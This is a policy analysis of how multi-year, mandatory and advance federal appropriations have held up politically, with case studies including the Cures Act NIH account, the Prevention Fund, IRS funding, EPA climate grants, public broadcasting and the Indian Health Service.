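David Lewis found a similar pattern for agencies in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002). Of the federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, 62 percent had ended by 1997, and political turnover was one of the main causes. The figure overstates how much work stopped, because Congress can close an agency and move its programs elsewhere.

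Congress can undo a program's original purpose by amending its law as well as by repealing it. Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan found in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (2008) that the political conditions under which a major law passes affect how likely Congress is to amend it later. Outright repeals of landmark laws are common enough that Nate Birkhead and a co-author have compiled a dataset of them covering 1877 to 2012, described in LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?*

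These studies support the assumption that risk clusters around changes of party control, but they don't measure how much a multi-year or mandatory appropriation lowers that risk. A simple comparison of annual and mandatory programs wouldn't measure it reliably either, because Congress may give mandatory funding mostly to programs that already have wide support. The drop from 10 percent to 2 percent in the illustration could therefore be far too large, and we can't check it against the 4 to 5 percent average.

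### Who defends the money

Organized beneficiaries are the people and institutions that receive a program's money and would lobby to keep it. They matter under any kind of funding, but longer funding is easier for them to defend. They have to help assemble a winning coalition every year to keep annual funding, but once money is enacted, they need only enough allies to block a cancellation, such as 41 senators against an ordinary repeal or a majority of one chamber against a rescission bill.

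Social Security is the standard example. The Congressional Research Service describes mandatory benefit programs as designed to create an expectation of stable payments, and tens of millions of retirees would notice at once if their payments fell.

Promised benefits protect a program less than benefits people already receive. Scheffler (2024) examines parts of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, that Congress or the courts later removed or scaled back. Some never took effect. Congress repealed one, a long-term care insurance program, in early 2013, before anyone had received a benefit. Scheffler attributes such losses partly to "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs", in which choices that help a law pass also make it easier to undo.

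A ten-year research appropriation can involve the same tradeoff. Spreading the money over later years makes the law easier to fit within budget limits, but nobody has yet received a grant from the year-eight installment, and its eventual recipients may still be in school. Early grants to laboratories in many states would give more members of Congress a reason to defend the program. They would also give those laboratories a reason to defend it even after better uses for the money appeared, which is part of Sterk's worry about interest groups.

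A new Congress takes office every two years. If an agency spends a program's first two years planning and awards the first grants in the third, almost nobody outside the agency would lose money if the next Congress canceled the program as soon as it took office.

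## What happened to the 21st Century Cures innovation account?

The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 laid out ten years of extra funding for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal agency for medical research. The resulting NIH Innovation Account was discretionary, though people often describe it as mandatory. NIH received nothing from it in any year until Congress appropriated the money.

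The Congressional Research Service's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding* (2026) describes two ways the account differed from ordinary annual funding. The money was exempt from caps on discretionary spending, up to a fixed amount each year, and it had no expiry date, whereas most NIH funding lasts one year. NIH's director could transfer it to other NIH accounts, but only for the research named in the act, which gave it some protection against redirection.

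The confusion may come from how the act set the money aside. Each year the Treasury transferred a scheduled sum into the account, but NIH could not use it until an appropriations act released it. This delayed some of the money for fiscal year 2025. OpenOMB's *NIH Innovation, CURES Act*, which reproduces the White House budget office's apportionments, lists that year's $127 million as discretionary. NIH could not use $69.6 million of it until Congress replaced stopgap resolutions with funding for the full year. Because the money had no expiry date, NIH could still use $47 million left from earlier years in fiscal year 2025.

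### From a mandatory fund to a yearly vote

The House had originally voted to make the money mandatory. Its version of the Cures bill, which passed 344 to 77 in July 2015, would have given NIH $8.75 billion over five years without further votes. Opponents, mostly Republicans, objected to new spending outside the appropriators' yearly control. An amendment to make the fund discretionary failed, but 141 members voted for it.

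The same dispute held up the bill in the Senate, where Democrats pressed for mandatory funding and Republicans resisted it. The compromise kept a multi-year schedule and an exemption from spending limits but restored the yearly vote. It also cut the planned average from $1.75 billion a year in the House version to about $480 million. The compromise passed the House 392 to 26 and the Senate 94 to 5. Elizabeth Warren, one of the five senators opposed, objected that later Congresses might never provide the promised money.

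The act scheduled about $6.3 billion in all, including $1 billion for states to fight opioid addiction and $500 million for the Food and Drug Administration. Congress paid for this by cutting mandatory spending. The largest saving, $3.5 billion, came from the Prevention and Public Health Fund, a mandatory account. Congress also ordered the sale of oil from the Strategic Petroleum Reserve and cut some Medicare and Medicaid payments. These savings became law in 2016, but NIH still needed an appropriation in each of the next ten years to receive its share.

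### The schedule

The act divided NIH's share among four programs. The Precision Medicine Initiative pays mainly for All of Us, which is collecting health data from a planned one million or more volunteers. The BRAIN Initiative develops tools for studying the brain, and the Cancer Moonshot funds cancer research. A small regenerative medicine program studies ways to repair damaged tissue.

| Fiscal year | Cancer Moonshot | BRAIN | Precision medicine | Regenerative medicine | Total, $ millions |
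|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 300 | 10 | 40 | 2 | 352 |
| 2018 | 300 | 86 | 100 | 10 | 496 |
| 2019 | 400 | 115 | 186 | 10 | 711 |
| 2020 | 195 | 140 | 149 | 8 | 492 |
| 2021 | 195 | 100 | 109 | – | 404 |
| 2022 | 194 | 152 | 150 | – | 496 |
| 2023 | 216 | 450 | 419 | – | 1,085 |
| 2024 | – | 172 | 235 | – | 407 |
| 2025 | – | 91 | 36 | – | 127 |
| 2026 | – | 195 | 31 | – | 226 |
| Total | 1,800 | 1,511 | 1,455 | 30 | 4,796 |

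Congress appropriated the full scheduled amount, through three changes of president and several changes of party control. Warren's fear that the money would never arrive proved wrong for the NIH account.

The schedule also limited the account's funding. For fiscal year 2025, Congress funded most of the government through a full-year continuing resolution, which would ordinarily have repeated the account's 2024 figure of $407 million, but it added a provision reducing the account to the scheduled $127 million. Any amount above the schedule would have counted against that year's spending cap. Most other NIH accounts stayed level, so nearly all of the $276 million fall in NIH's total budget that year came from this provision.

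### Why the schedule held

The exemption gave appropriators little reason to cut the account, because a cut would not have freed room under the caps for anything else. The best evidence that this mattered is the president's budget request for fiscal year 2026, which proposed cutting NIH's total budget by 40.6 percent but requested the full $226 million for the Innovation Account.

However, the account never faced a Congress determined to cut medical research. Lawmakers also rejected the 2026 cuts to the rest of NIH and increased NIH's total budget by 1 percent. In earlier years they had been generous with money that had no exemption. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Institutes of Health (NIH)* found that the agency's budget grew by more than 5 percent a year from 2016 to 2019.

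The Cures Act also authorized ordinary appropriations for NIH as a whole, without an exemption from the budget caps, including $36.5 billion for fiscal year 2020. NIH's total budget that year was $41.7 billion, which includes money from a few other sources, but too little to explain the gap. Congress was willing to exceed the act's figures even when the money counted against the caps, so it might well have funded the four programs without special treatment.

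The record therefore can't show that the design caused the schedule to hold. The nearly unanimous final vote suggests that it may have held because members of both parties wanted to fund this research. The design and the broad support were both present from the start, and no similar NIH program without the exemption ran alongside these four for comparison.

### How BRAIN lost more than half its budget

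The schedule covered only part of each program's budget. BRAIN also receives "base" funding, which Congress provides each year through the regular budgets of ten NIH institutes and centers. The table combines figures from the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget* with the 2026 figures from *Neuroscience, BRAIN Initiative gain budget in ‘bad’ NIH funding bill*, published by the neuroscience news site The Transmitter.

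| Fiscal year | Base funding | Cures money | BRAIN total, $ millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 468 | 152 | 620 |
| 2023 | 230 | 450 | 680 |
| 2024 | 230 | 172 | 402 |
| 2025 | 230 | 91 | 321 |
| 2026 | 234 | 195 | 429 |

In 2023, BRAIN's Cures money rose by $298 million, but Congress cut its base funding by $238 million. BRAIN gained only $60 million, because most of the increase replaced funding it already had. This trade was attractive to appropriators because Cures money was exempt from spending limits, so they could support BRAIN with it and use the savings from its base elsewhere.

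When Cures money fell the next year, Congress did not restore BRAIN's base funding. The program's total funding fell by 41 percent in 2024 and by another 20 percent in 2025. Senators had proposed returning funding to its 2023 level, but the House left the extra money out of the full-year funding bill (Askham, 2025, *U.S. BRAIN Initiative set to lose $81 million this year*). Cory Miller, a neuroscientist at the University of California, San Diego, told Askham that the cuts had halted the program's next step, which was to apply its findings about cells and circuits to the human brain.

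From 2023 to 2026, BRAIN received $1.832 billion. If Congress had provided no Cures money but had kept the base at its 2022 level, BRAIN would have received $1.872 billion. The Cures money therefore did not make up for the base funding that Congress withdrew. Congress might have cut the base anyway, so this doesn't prove that the schedule left BRAIN worse off, but it does show that paying the scheduled sums in full did not protect the program's budget.

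A sudden drop is especially damaging because NIH usually commits to a project for several years but funds each year from that year's appropriation. Suppose BRAIN had spent its whole $680 million in 2023 on four-year projects, with a quarter of them ending each year. Continuing the other three quarters would have cost $510 million in 2024, when BRAIN had only $402 million. NIH would have had to shrink existing projects and award no new ones.

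Cures funds did not expire, so NIH could legally have reduced the later drop in funding by saving some of the 2023 money. Holding back $222 million and spending it over the next three years would have given BRAIN a level $458 million a year. But this would have cut the program by 26 percent in 2023, when Congress had increased its budget, and left NIH with a large uncommitted balance that Congress could rescind.

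Congress could have avoided the 2023 peak by scheduling BRAIN's $1.511 billion evenly, at about $151 million a year. That would still have left a gap at the end of the decade unless appropriators raised base funding as the Cures money ran out, which the schedule did not commit them to do.

### All of Us and the Cancer Moonshot

In All of Us, as in BRAIN, Cures money replaced base funding. The program's total budget was $541 million in both 2022 and 2023, but the Cures share rose from $150 million to $419 million and the base fell by the same amount, from $391 million to $122 million.

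The base then stayed at $122 million as the Cures money declined. All of Us had $357 million in 2024 and $158 million in 2025, which was 71 percent less than in 2023. Its scheduled Cures money fell again in 2026, to $31 million. A program that follows volunteers' health over many years can't easily adjust to such swings, because it has to keep samples, maintain records and stay in touch with people it has already enrolled.

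The Cancer Moonshot fared better. Its Cures money ended after 2023, when it received $216 million. In 2024 Congress raised the regular budget of the National Cancer Institute, the part of NIH that runs the Moonshot, by about $120 million. This replaced a little over half of the lost money, so the institute's total budget fell by about $100 million, to $7.22 billion.

By 2026 the institute's regular budget had reached $7.35 billion, slightly more than its 2023 total with Cures money included. But judging by the index the Congressional Research Service uses, biomedical research costs rose about 9 percent over those three years, so the institute could buy less than before. The institute can also spend its regular budget on other cancer research, so the budget's recovery doesn't mean that the Moonshot's projects recovered. President Biden had asked for new mandatory money for the Moonshot in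 his 2025 budget, but Congress did not provide it.

The size of the institution around each program may help explain the difference. The Moonshot's last $216 million was about 3 percent of the cancer institute's budget, and Congress could increase that budget without singling out the Moonshot. Cures money made up two-thirds of BRAIN's budget at its peak and more than three-quarters of All of Us's, so neither program could absorb the loss as easily.

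### The gap in 2027

Cures funding ended on September 30, 2026, the last day of fiscal year 2026, as Congress had scheduled a decade earlier. "The end of Cures Act funding was not a surprise," Alice Luo Clayton, a former senior science adviser to BRAIN, said in The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative*. BRAIN needs an 83 percent increase in base funding, or $195 million more, to keep its 2026 budget.

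In March 2026, 150 groups, including the American Brain Coalition (2026), asked Congress for $468 million for BRAIN in 2027. This would double its base, returning it to the 2022 level, and raise the total budget by 9 percent from 2026. The total would still be far below its 2023 peak.

The House Appropriations Committee approved its health spending bill on June 9 in a 34–28 party-line vote, according to O'Toole and Prest in *AAMC, NIH Coalition Issue Statements on House FY27 HHS Spending Bill*. The committee rejected the president's proposal to cut NIH by more than 10 percent, the Consortium of Social Science Associations (COSSA) reported. But the bill contains no Cures money.

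The committee found enough new money to replace the Cures funds across NIH as a whole. The House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education, and Related Agencies* puts the bill's NIH total at $48.8 billion, up $100 million from 2026. The 2026 total appears to include the $226 million from the Innovation Account, so NIH's other accounts would rise by about $325 million combined.

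Much of that increase would go to other research. The cancer institute would gain $110 million, even though its Cures money ended three years earlier. The National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke, one of BRAIN's two main funders, would gain $62 million in regular funding but lose the $97.5 million it received from Cures in 2026. If it gave BRAIN the whole $62 million and the other institutes contributed the same amount as in 2026, BRAIN would have $296 million in 2027, 31 percent less than the year before.

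The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own version of the bill on November 16. Its *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* lists $209.9 billion in base discretionary funding, about $8 billion more than the House bill's total. The higher total gives senators more room to replace BRAIN's lost money, but they also have many other programs to restore, since the House bill would cut job training and public health. Negotiators had not settled the final amounts by late November, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

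## How have truly mandatory accounts fared?

Several programs have received money without a yearly vote, as the House first wanted for the Cures account, and their records differ widely. Congress renewed one research fund for a second full decade but canceled two-thirds of the IRS's ten-year money in less than four years.

### Three accounts from one law

Congress created three of these accounts in the Affordable Care Act of 2010, which passed without a Republican vote. The Prevention and Public Health Fund pays for vaccination, disease tracking and similar work. A trust fund pays for patient-centered outcomes research, which compares how well existing treatments work. The third account funds the Center for Medicare and Medicaid Innovation, which tests new ways of paying doctors and hospitals.

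Public health advocates had wanted prevention money that did not depend on yearly appropriations. Congress provided $500 million for fiscal year 2010, rising to $2 billion a year from 2015 with no end date. The table, based on the Congressional Research Service's *Prevention and Public Health Fund* (2024), compares that schedule with the amounts the fund received.

| Fiscal years | Schedule in the 2010 law | Schedule after later laws | Delivered, $ millions |
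|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2012 | 2,250 | 2,250 | 2,250 |
| 2013–2017 | 8,750 | 5,000 | 4,667 |
| 2018–2023 | 12,000 | 5,700 | 5,361 |
| Total | 23,000 | 12,950 | 12,278 |

The fund delivered 53 percent of the original amount. Congress removed about $10 billion by amending the schedule, and automatic cuts took another $671 million.

Congress amended the schedule five times, usually to offset the cost of something else in the same law. A 2012 law that extended a payroll tax cut took $6.25 billion. The Cures Act took $3.5 billion, and a stopgap spending law in December 2017 took $750 million. In February 2018 Congress restored $400 million for 2019 to 2021 but took about four times as much from later years. In December 2022 it lowered the amounts for 2026 to 2029. These cuts all applied to fiscal years that had not yet begun, so no clinic or health department lost a grant it already held.

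The fund has done better recently. Two hundred organizations opposed cutting it through reconciliation in a letter published by AAVMC, the association of veterinary medical colleges. The funding schedule in the U.S. Code's *Prevention and Public Health Fund* was the same in February 2026 as two years earlier, so the 2025 reconciliation law did not change it. The amount rose from $1.3 billion in 2025 to $1.525 billion in 2026, and returns to $2 billion in 2030 under current law.

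The fund's money was also redirected. The 2010 law let the health secretary choose which prevention programs to fund, and in 2013 the secretary moved $454 million, almost half of that year's money, to enrolling people in health insurance. Both supporters and opponents of the fund objected. Since 2014, appropriators have named the recipients in each year's spending act and barred further transfers. The fund still receives its total automatically, but appropriators decide each program's share every year.

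The fund also did not clearly add to public health spending. Most of it goes to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and the Congressional Research Service found that CDC's overall funding, adjusted for inflation, never exceeded its 2010 level from 2011 to 2023. By 2023 the fund was paying 61 percent of the cost of CDC's immunization program. As with the BRAIN Initiative, secure money may have replaced ordinary appropriations that Congress would otherwise have made.

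Outcomes research had steadier funding. The Congressional Research Service's *Funding for ACA-Established Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Trust Fund (PCORTF) Extended Through FY2029* lists three sources of income for 2010 to 2019: appropriations, fees on health insurance plans and transfers from Medicare. The trust fund distributed about $4 billion from 2012 to 2019, with the annual amount rising from $150 million to an estimated $703 million. About 80 percent went to the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, a nonprofit that Congress had authorized in the same law, and the rest went to the health department.

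The funding law expired on September 30, 2019, before Congress had agreed on a renewal. It was still lapsed in late November, when Sarata (2019) updated lawmakers in *Funding for ACA-Established Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Trust Fund (PCORTF) Expired in FY2019*. In December, Congress renewed it for ten years as part of a large spending law. AAMC's *Congress Passes PCORI Renewal, DSH Delay, Extenders, and Tax Policies* explains that lawmakers dropped the Medicare transfer and increased the appropriations to make up for it. Those appropriations rise from $275.5 million in 2020 to $399 million in 2029, about $3.3 billion in all, and the insurance fees continue.

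The innovation center received $10 billion for fiscal years 2011 to 2019. Section 1115A of the Social Security Act provides another $10 billion for each decade after that, available until expended. The second $10 billion therefore became available in fiscal year 2020 without a new vote, under a president who had campaigned to repeal the law that created the center. The outcomes research fund, which lapsed in 2019, would not have lapsed then if its law had used the same wording.

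### Automatic cuts

Sequestration is an automatic cut that takes the same percentage from many accounts. Under a deficit-control law that Congress strengthened in 2011, the president orders one for mandatory programs every year. OMB calculates the percentage, and the cut takes effect when the fiscal year begins on October 1. Social Security and Medicaid are exempt, and most Medicare payments lose no more than 2 percent, but smaller mandatory accounts generally lose the full percentage unless Congress has exempted them.

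The Prevention Fund first lost money this way in 2013. Its yearly loss has ranged from about 5 to 7 percent and has been 5.7 percent since 2021. The cut for 2026 was $87 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) Funding Overview* (2026). At 5.7 percent, a mandatory research account of $1 billion a year would lose $57 million annually, or $570 million over a decade, without any member of Congress voting to cut it.

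Some accounts later recover the money withheld under sequestration. OpenOMB's *Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Trust Fund* reproduces an apportionment, apparently for 2022, in which OMB withheld 5.7 percent of the fund's appropriation, fees and interest, about $37.7 million, and released $34.9 million it had withheld earlier. Sequestration therefore works more like a delay than a loss for this fund, but the Prevention Fund has not recovered its withheld money.

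### Short renewals for diabetes research

The Special Diabetes Program pays for type 1 diabetes research at NIH. A sister program pays for diabetes care and prevention among American Indians and Alaska Natives, and Congress usually renews the two together. The research program has provided more than $3.5 billion since 1997, according to the patient group Breakthrough T1D (2026).

Both programs are mandatory, but their funding laws rarely last long. *Special Diabetes Program for Indians gains temporary extension* (2025) reported that Congress had not passed a long extension of the sister program since 2017. Congress also kept that program's funding at $150 million a year for about two decades.

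The research program received $159.2 million for fiscal year 2025. The deal that ended the 43-day shutdown in November 2025 provided its next funding, which lasted only until January 30, 2026. A few days after that date, Congress passed a full-year spending act that extended the program to December 31, 2026, and raised its funding to $200 million for the year. *Senator Collins Secures Record Funding for Special Diabetes Program*, from Senator Susan Collins's office, calls this the highest level in the program's history. Collins chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee and is the lead sponsor of a bill to renew both programs for longer.

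The bill was still in committee in May 2026, according to *Special Diabetes Program for Indians Faces Funding Cliff Without Congressional Reauthorization* (2026) from NCUIH, an urban Indian health organization. A wider health package could include a renewal, but on November 24 committee leaders were still looking for ways to pay for one. National Journal's *Committee leaders seek new pay-fors for potential health care package* (2026) reported that the administration had drained the Medicare Improvement Fund, which they might have used. The next stopgap spending law, due by December 11, could also include a short extension.

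Short renewals cause problems even when funding continues. An Indian Health Service official told Cronkite News, in *Indian Country diabetes funding set to expire yet again* (2024), that it is "very difficult to run a program" on one-year renewals. Another said that uncertain funding worsens staff turnover at rural clinics. Similarly, a four-year study that began in early 2026 would outlast the current funding law by about three years, so NIH would have to set aside the full cost at the start or count on several more renewals.

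### The tax agency's $79.4 billion

The Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022 gave the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) $79.4 billion on top of its annual funding, available until September 30, 2031. Democrats passed the act through reconciliation without Republican votes. *Snapshot* (2026), from the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the IRS, lists four later cancellations of the funding. The spending figures for 2024 and 2025 come from Kiplinger's *Congress Claws Back Another $20 Billion from the IRS* and *IRS cuts* (2025).

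| Law | Canceled, $ billions | Total the IRS had spent, $ billions |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal Responsibility Act, June 2023 | 1.4 | – |
| Spending act for 2024, March 2024 | 20.2 | 6.9 by June 2024 |
| Full-year continuing resolution for 2025, March 2025 | 20.2 | 13.8 by March 2025 |
| Spending act for 2026, February 2026 | 11.7 | 16.5 by March 2026 |

The IRS kept about $26 billion. Congress took $41.8 billion from enforcement, which had been the largest part, and left it with $3.8 billion.

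A hostile new majority explains at most part of the loss. President Biden, who had signed the Inflation Reduction Act, also signed the first two cuts as part of larger deals with a Republican House. The third cut repeated the second because the continuing resolution for 2025 carried forward the 2024 act's cancellations along with its funding. The fourth came after Republicans had won control of Congress and the presidency, but negotiators from both parties had agreed to it, according to Glover (2026) in *IRS Funding Boost Faces $11.7B Cut In Bipartisan Package*. The cut was a small part of a thousand-page bill that also funded the Pentagon and the health department.

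The Congressional Budget Office estimated that canceling the last $11.7 billion would lose the government more than it saved, reducing tax revenue by $38.6 billion over ten years because the IRS would take fewer enforcement actions. An account can therefore bring in more money than it costs and still be a convenient source of savings for a spending bill.

As with prevention and brain research, some of the long-term money replaced annual funding. IRS officials told TIGTA that the agency had spent about $5.1 billion of it on costs its regular appropriation did not cover, mostly salaries and computer systems. But the IRS also used the money to keep critical work going when annual funding lapsed in October 2025 and February 2026.

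The agency has $9.5 billion left, and Congress could cancel much of it before it is spent. After more than 31,000 employees left under resignation and retirement programs, the agency's use of this money fell from about $2 billion in six months to $787 million in the next six. At that pace, the balance would last about six years, slightly past its expiry date.

### What the climate programs had committed

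The Inflation Reduction Act also funded more than 80 climate and environmental programs. In the reconciliation law of July 2025, Congress canceled the uncommitted money in 47 of them. Heatmap's *Here’s How Much Money Biden Actually Spent From the IRA* used Congressional Budget Office estimates to calculate that agencies had already committed about 66 percent of the $93.4 billion in those 47 programs, which left $31.7 billion for Congress to cancel.

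Losses at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) depended heavily on how much each program had committed, according to GAO's *IRA*, a July 2026 review.

| EPA program | Provided | Committed | Canceled, $ millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate pollution reduction grants | 5,000 | 4,904 | 96 |
| Methane emissions reduction | 1,550 | 1,399 | 149 |
| Clean heavy-duty vehicles | 1,000 | 602 | 398 |
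| Environmental data for construction materials | 250 | 23 | 226 |
| Diesel emissions reduction | 60 | Less than 1 | 60 |

EPA made most of these commitments late. The 15 programs in the review had $11.5 billion in total. EPA committed about $2 billion of that in fiscal years 2023 and 2024 combined and $8.3 billion in fiscal year 2025. If Congress had acted a year earlier, it could have canceled most of the money.

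Congress had provided the Department of Agriculture with more than $18 billion for conservation in yearly installments, but only about $10 billion was available by the time Biden left office. The department had committed about $7 billion of it. Congress canceled roughly $11 billion. The department could not have protected all of that money by working faster, because it had never had the legal power to commit much of it.

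Committing money protected it from Congress but not from the executive branch. EPA had committed the whole $27 billion Greenhouse Gas Reduction Fund, which paid for clean-energy lending and solar power. Senators Capito (2025, *H.R. 1*) and Whitehouse (2025), the senior Republican and Democrat on the responsible committee, both said the 2025 law canceled the fund's uncommitted money. But EPA terminated the grants and argued that the law let it recover $17 billion still in recipients' accounts, according to E&E News' *Why the megalaw didn’t kill Biden’s biggest climate program*.

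In August 2026 the full federal appeals court in Washington upheld an order that stops the administration from freezing $20 billion of those grants, as Law360's *DC Circ. Leaves EPA Grant Injunction Intact* reported. Chemnick and Guillén (2026), in *Biden’s flagship ‘green bank’ program may soon be back*, cautioned that the ruling might not end the dispute. According to the Environmental Protection Network, EPA said it could no longer oversee the fund's other $7 billion in grants, which were for solar projects, because Congress had canceled the money for administering them. A program's small administrative budget may therefore need as much protection as its grants.

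### Why some accounts kept their money

Partisan origin seems to matter, but it can't be the whole explanation. Congress renewed the outcomes research fund for ten years but cut the Prevention Fund almost in half, though both came from the same party-line law.

Differences between the two funds may explain this. The Prevention Fund had a larger appropriation and no end date, so cutting it offered savings in every future year that scorekeepers count. The outcomes fund received only a few hundred million dollars a year in appropriations and drew more than half of its income from insurance fees. It also had one main recipient and a dedicated coalition, the Partnership to Improve Patient Care, that campaigned for renewal. Prevention Fund money was spread across existing CDC programs, and Congress could cut funding for later years without immediately ending any of those programs.

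The IRS account was also much larger than the diabetes research program, so a single $20.2 billion cut to it saved as much on paper as canceling the diabetes program for a century. Patients in every state lobby for diabetes research, while few people lobby for more tax audits. The IRS also had a large unspent balance for years. Three months after the second cut, it had spent only 9 percent of its original $79.4 billion.

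Renewal dates can help a small, popular program because its supporters can attach an extension to a spending bill that Congress has to pass. Diabetes research got its largest budget ever this way, but the same act took $11.7 billion from the IRS. Must-pass bills seem to help whichever programs the negotiators want to protect. Even a program with enough support for renewal can miss its date, as the outcomes fund did when it lapsed in 2019.

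Six cases can't show how much each of these factors matters, because the factors tend to occur together. The IRS account was large, partisan and spent slowly, and it had few organized defenders, while the diabetes program was small and had support from both parties. The six accounts also aren't a random sample, because they leave out programs that Congress ended early or never made mandatory.

The EPA programs offer a better comparison because they shared an agency, a founding law and a date of cancellation. Among them, committing money quickly clearly kept it out of Congress's reach, but politics may also have influenced the result. Congress exempted the $3 billion program for cleaner ports, which an early House draft would have cut. The program's supporters may have saved it, or there may have been too little left to be worth cancelling, since EPA had already committed nearly all of the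 money.

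## Do advance appropriations hold when politics turns?

Congress can cancel advance appropriations before an agency is able to commit them, as it could with the later installments of the farm conservation money. Congress has used them for public broadcasting, hospitals and a stockpile of medicines, partly to protect those programs from its own yearly disputes. They worked well against shutdowns and late budgets, but they did not save a program that a majority wanted to end.

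### Public broadcasting's two-year lead

In 1967 a private panel, the Carnegie Commission on Educational Television, proposed what became the Corporation for Public Broadcasting. The commission wanted to fund it with a tax on television sales so that it would not depend on yearly appropriations. Congress created the corporation but funded it through annual appropriations instead. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Public Broadcasting* (2026), the Ford administration later proposed appropriating the money five years ahead, and Congress settled on two years in 1975.

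A House committee said advance funding would help in "eliminating both the risk of and the appearance of undue interference" with public broadcasting. A member of Congress who disliked a documentary could still vote to cut the Corporation for Public Broadcasting's next appropriation, but the cut would not take effect for two years. The two-year lead also helped with planning programs.

George W. Bush's administration asked Congress to cancel between $10 million and $220 million of this money for each fiscal year from 2006 to 2010. But Congress kept making appropriations two years ahead.

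Congress also limited how the corporation could spend its money. By law, 89 percent went to stations and program producers, 6 percent to shared services and 5 percent to administration. About $476 million of a $535 million appropriation would go out as grants. Nearly 1,500 stations received money, so the corporation had beneficiaries across the country.

In March 2025 Congress gave the Corporation for Public Broadcasting $535 million for fiscal year 2027. The next month, the White House moved to dismiss three of its five directors, which would have left the board too small to conduct business. On May 28 the president asked Congress to cancel the $535 million for 2027 and another $535 million for 2026, which together made up $1.07 billion of a $9.4 billion request.

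The House first passed the Rescissions Act of 2025 on June 12, by 214 votes to 212. The Senate passed it 51 to 48 on July 17, under a 1974 law that lets such bills pass without the usual 60 votes. It became law on July 24, canceling the 2027 money that the same Congress had provided about four months earlier.

On August 1 the corporation announced that it would wind down. Appropriators in both chambers had left it out of their bills for 2026, and in January 2026 its board voted to dissolve it. Congress could still fund a successor because it has not repealed the law that authorized the corporation.

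The corporation still had some money from earlier years. It gave $57.9 million to a new organization for radio distribution and agreed to provide $36 million to National Public Radio (NPR), which had sued over the change. This money eased the closure but could not replace two years of station grants.

In fiscal year 2024 those grants had supplied 10.6 percent of public television stations' revenue and 6 percent of public radio stations'. Many rural stations depended on them much more heavily. Some stations have since announced layoffs, program cuts or plans to close. NPR and the Public Broadcasting Service, the main national television distributor, have cut back but still operate.

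The closure also disrupted a separate program that the corporation ran for the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to upgrade stations' emergency warning equipment. In August 2025 FEMA offered the next $40 million to state, tribal and territorial emergency agencies instead. Its notice did not mention public stations, which had been the program's main recipients.

### Veterans' hospitals and the habit of late budgets

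Hospitals need advance appropriations because Congress rarely finishes its spending bills on time. Under a 2009 law, Congress has funded most medical care at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) a year ahead.

The Congressional Research Service's *Advance Appropriations for the Indian Health Service* (2020) summarizes a 2018 GAO review. VA officials told GAO that uncertain funding had made it hard to recruit medical staff and that advance appropriations had helped. The advance money also let the department buy more supplies, such as vaccines, at a time and at lower prices. The evidence on hiring comes from officials' accounts rather than a measured fall in vacancies.

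Funding hospitals a year early requires estimating their costs a year early. The VA's standard benefits package makes those costs easier to predict. The VA can also ask for more money in the regular appropriation for the year, which it calls a "second bite of the apple". The advance for veterans' care works as a secure minimum, and Congress usually adds to it when costs turn out higher.

### The Indian Health Service before and after

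The Indian Health Service (IHS), which provides care to American Indians and Alaska Natives, had no such protection until recently. From fiscal year 1997 to 2020, it began only one year, 2006, with a full-year appropriation. It spent an average of almost five months a year under stopgap resolutions.

Tribes run more than half of the agency's programs under contract. Each stopgap required new paperwork for those contracts, and according to GAO, a short extension took as much work as a full year's funding. Anthony Locklear leads the National Indian Health Board, which represents tribes on health policy. He told senators in *Written Testimony of Mr. Anthony (A.C.) Locklear II* (2025) that some tribes had to reconcile their budgets up to 21 times in one fiscal year.

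Stopgaps also raised costs directly. Health facilities in Alaska save money by having winter heating oil delivered by barge before the rivers and coasts become hard to reach. Under a stopgap they could not afford to buy in bulk, so some had to come later by small plane, at a higher price.

Shutdowns were worse. During the 35-day shutdown of 2018–19, the agency kept its clinics open under the exception for protecting life, but most of its staff worked without pay. Tribally run programs received no new federal money, and some reported running out of medicines. Locklear said many tribes lost doctors to hospitals the shutdown had not affected.

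Members of Congress had introduced bills to allow advance appropriations for the agency since 2014, and Congress first provided them in 2022. The 43-day shutdown of 2025 was their first real test. On the first day of the shutdown, the agency's acting director, Smith (2025), wrote to tribal leaders that $5.2 billion was already available for fiscal year 2026 and that all employees would keep working and be paid.

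The contrast with 2018–19 is fairly good evidence that the advance appropriation worked, since the 2025 shutdown lasted longer and the agency had no regular appropriation during either shutdown. However, the National Indian Health Board's *Federal Shutdown Ends* (2025) also credits leftover funds and payments from patients' insurers.

Congress had also left six budget lines out of the advance, including those for clinic construction, sanitation projects and electronic health records. The agency had to stop new payments for tribes' administrative costs and for leases on tribal buildings, so a clinic could have money for its nurses while its federal lease payment was late. In fiscal year 2025, administrative costs had received about $979 million and leases about $349 million.

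The arrangement itself came under threat in 2025, when the administration left advance appropriations for the agency out of its 2026 budget request. House members of both parties objected at a hearing that Native News Online covered in *Lawmakers Vow to Restore Tribal Healthcare Protections Cut by Trump Administration*. "We will be retaining advanced appropriations," said Tom Cole, the Republican chairman of the House Appropriations Committee and a citizen of the Chickasaw Nation.

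Congress then passed $5.31 billion for fiscal year 2027, according to the National Indian Health Board's *Congress Passes Minibus, Funding the Indian Health Service*. The Indian Health Service can therefore keep paying for most care if the current stopgap expires on December 11, 2026 with nothing to replace it. The administration has since changed its position. In HHS's *IHS Testimony on the President's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget* (2026), the agency's chief of staff requested $5.6 billion in advance for 2028.

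Advance appropriations suit the IHS less well than the VA. The IHS has no standard benefits package from which to predict its costs, and its funding has generally fallen short of patients' needs. It also cannot count on getting more money later if costs rise. In 2016, for example, a court decision led the agency to accept much higher lease costs, which it first covered with money meant for inflation. An advance appropriation set before such an increase may be too small, even though the agency knows the amount early.

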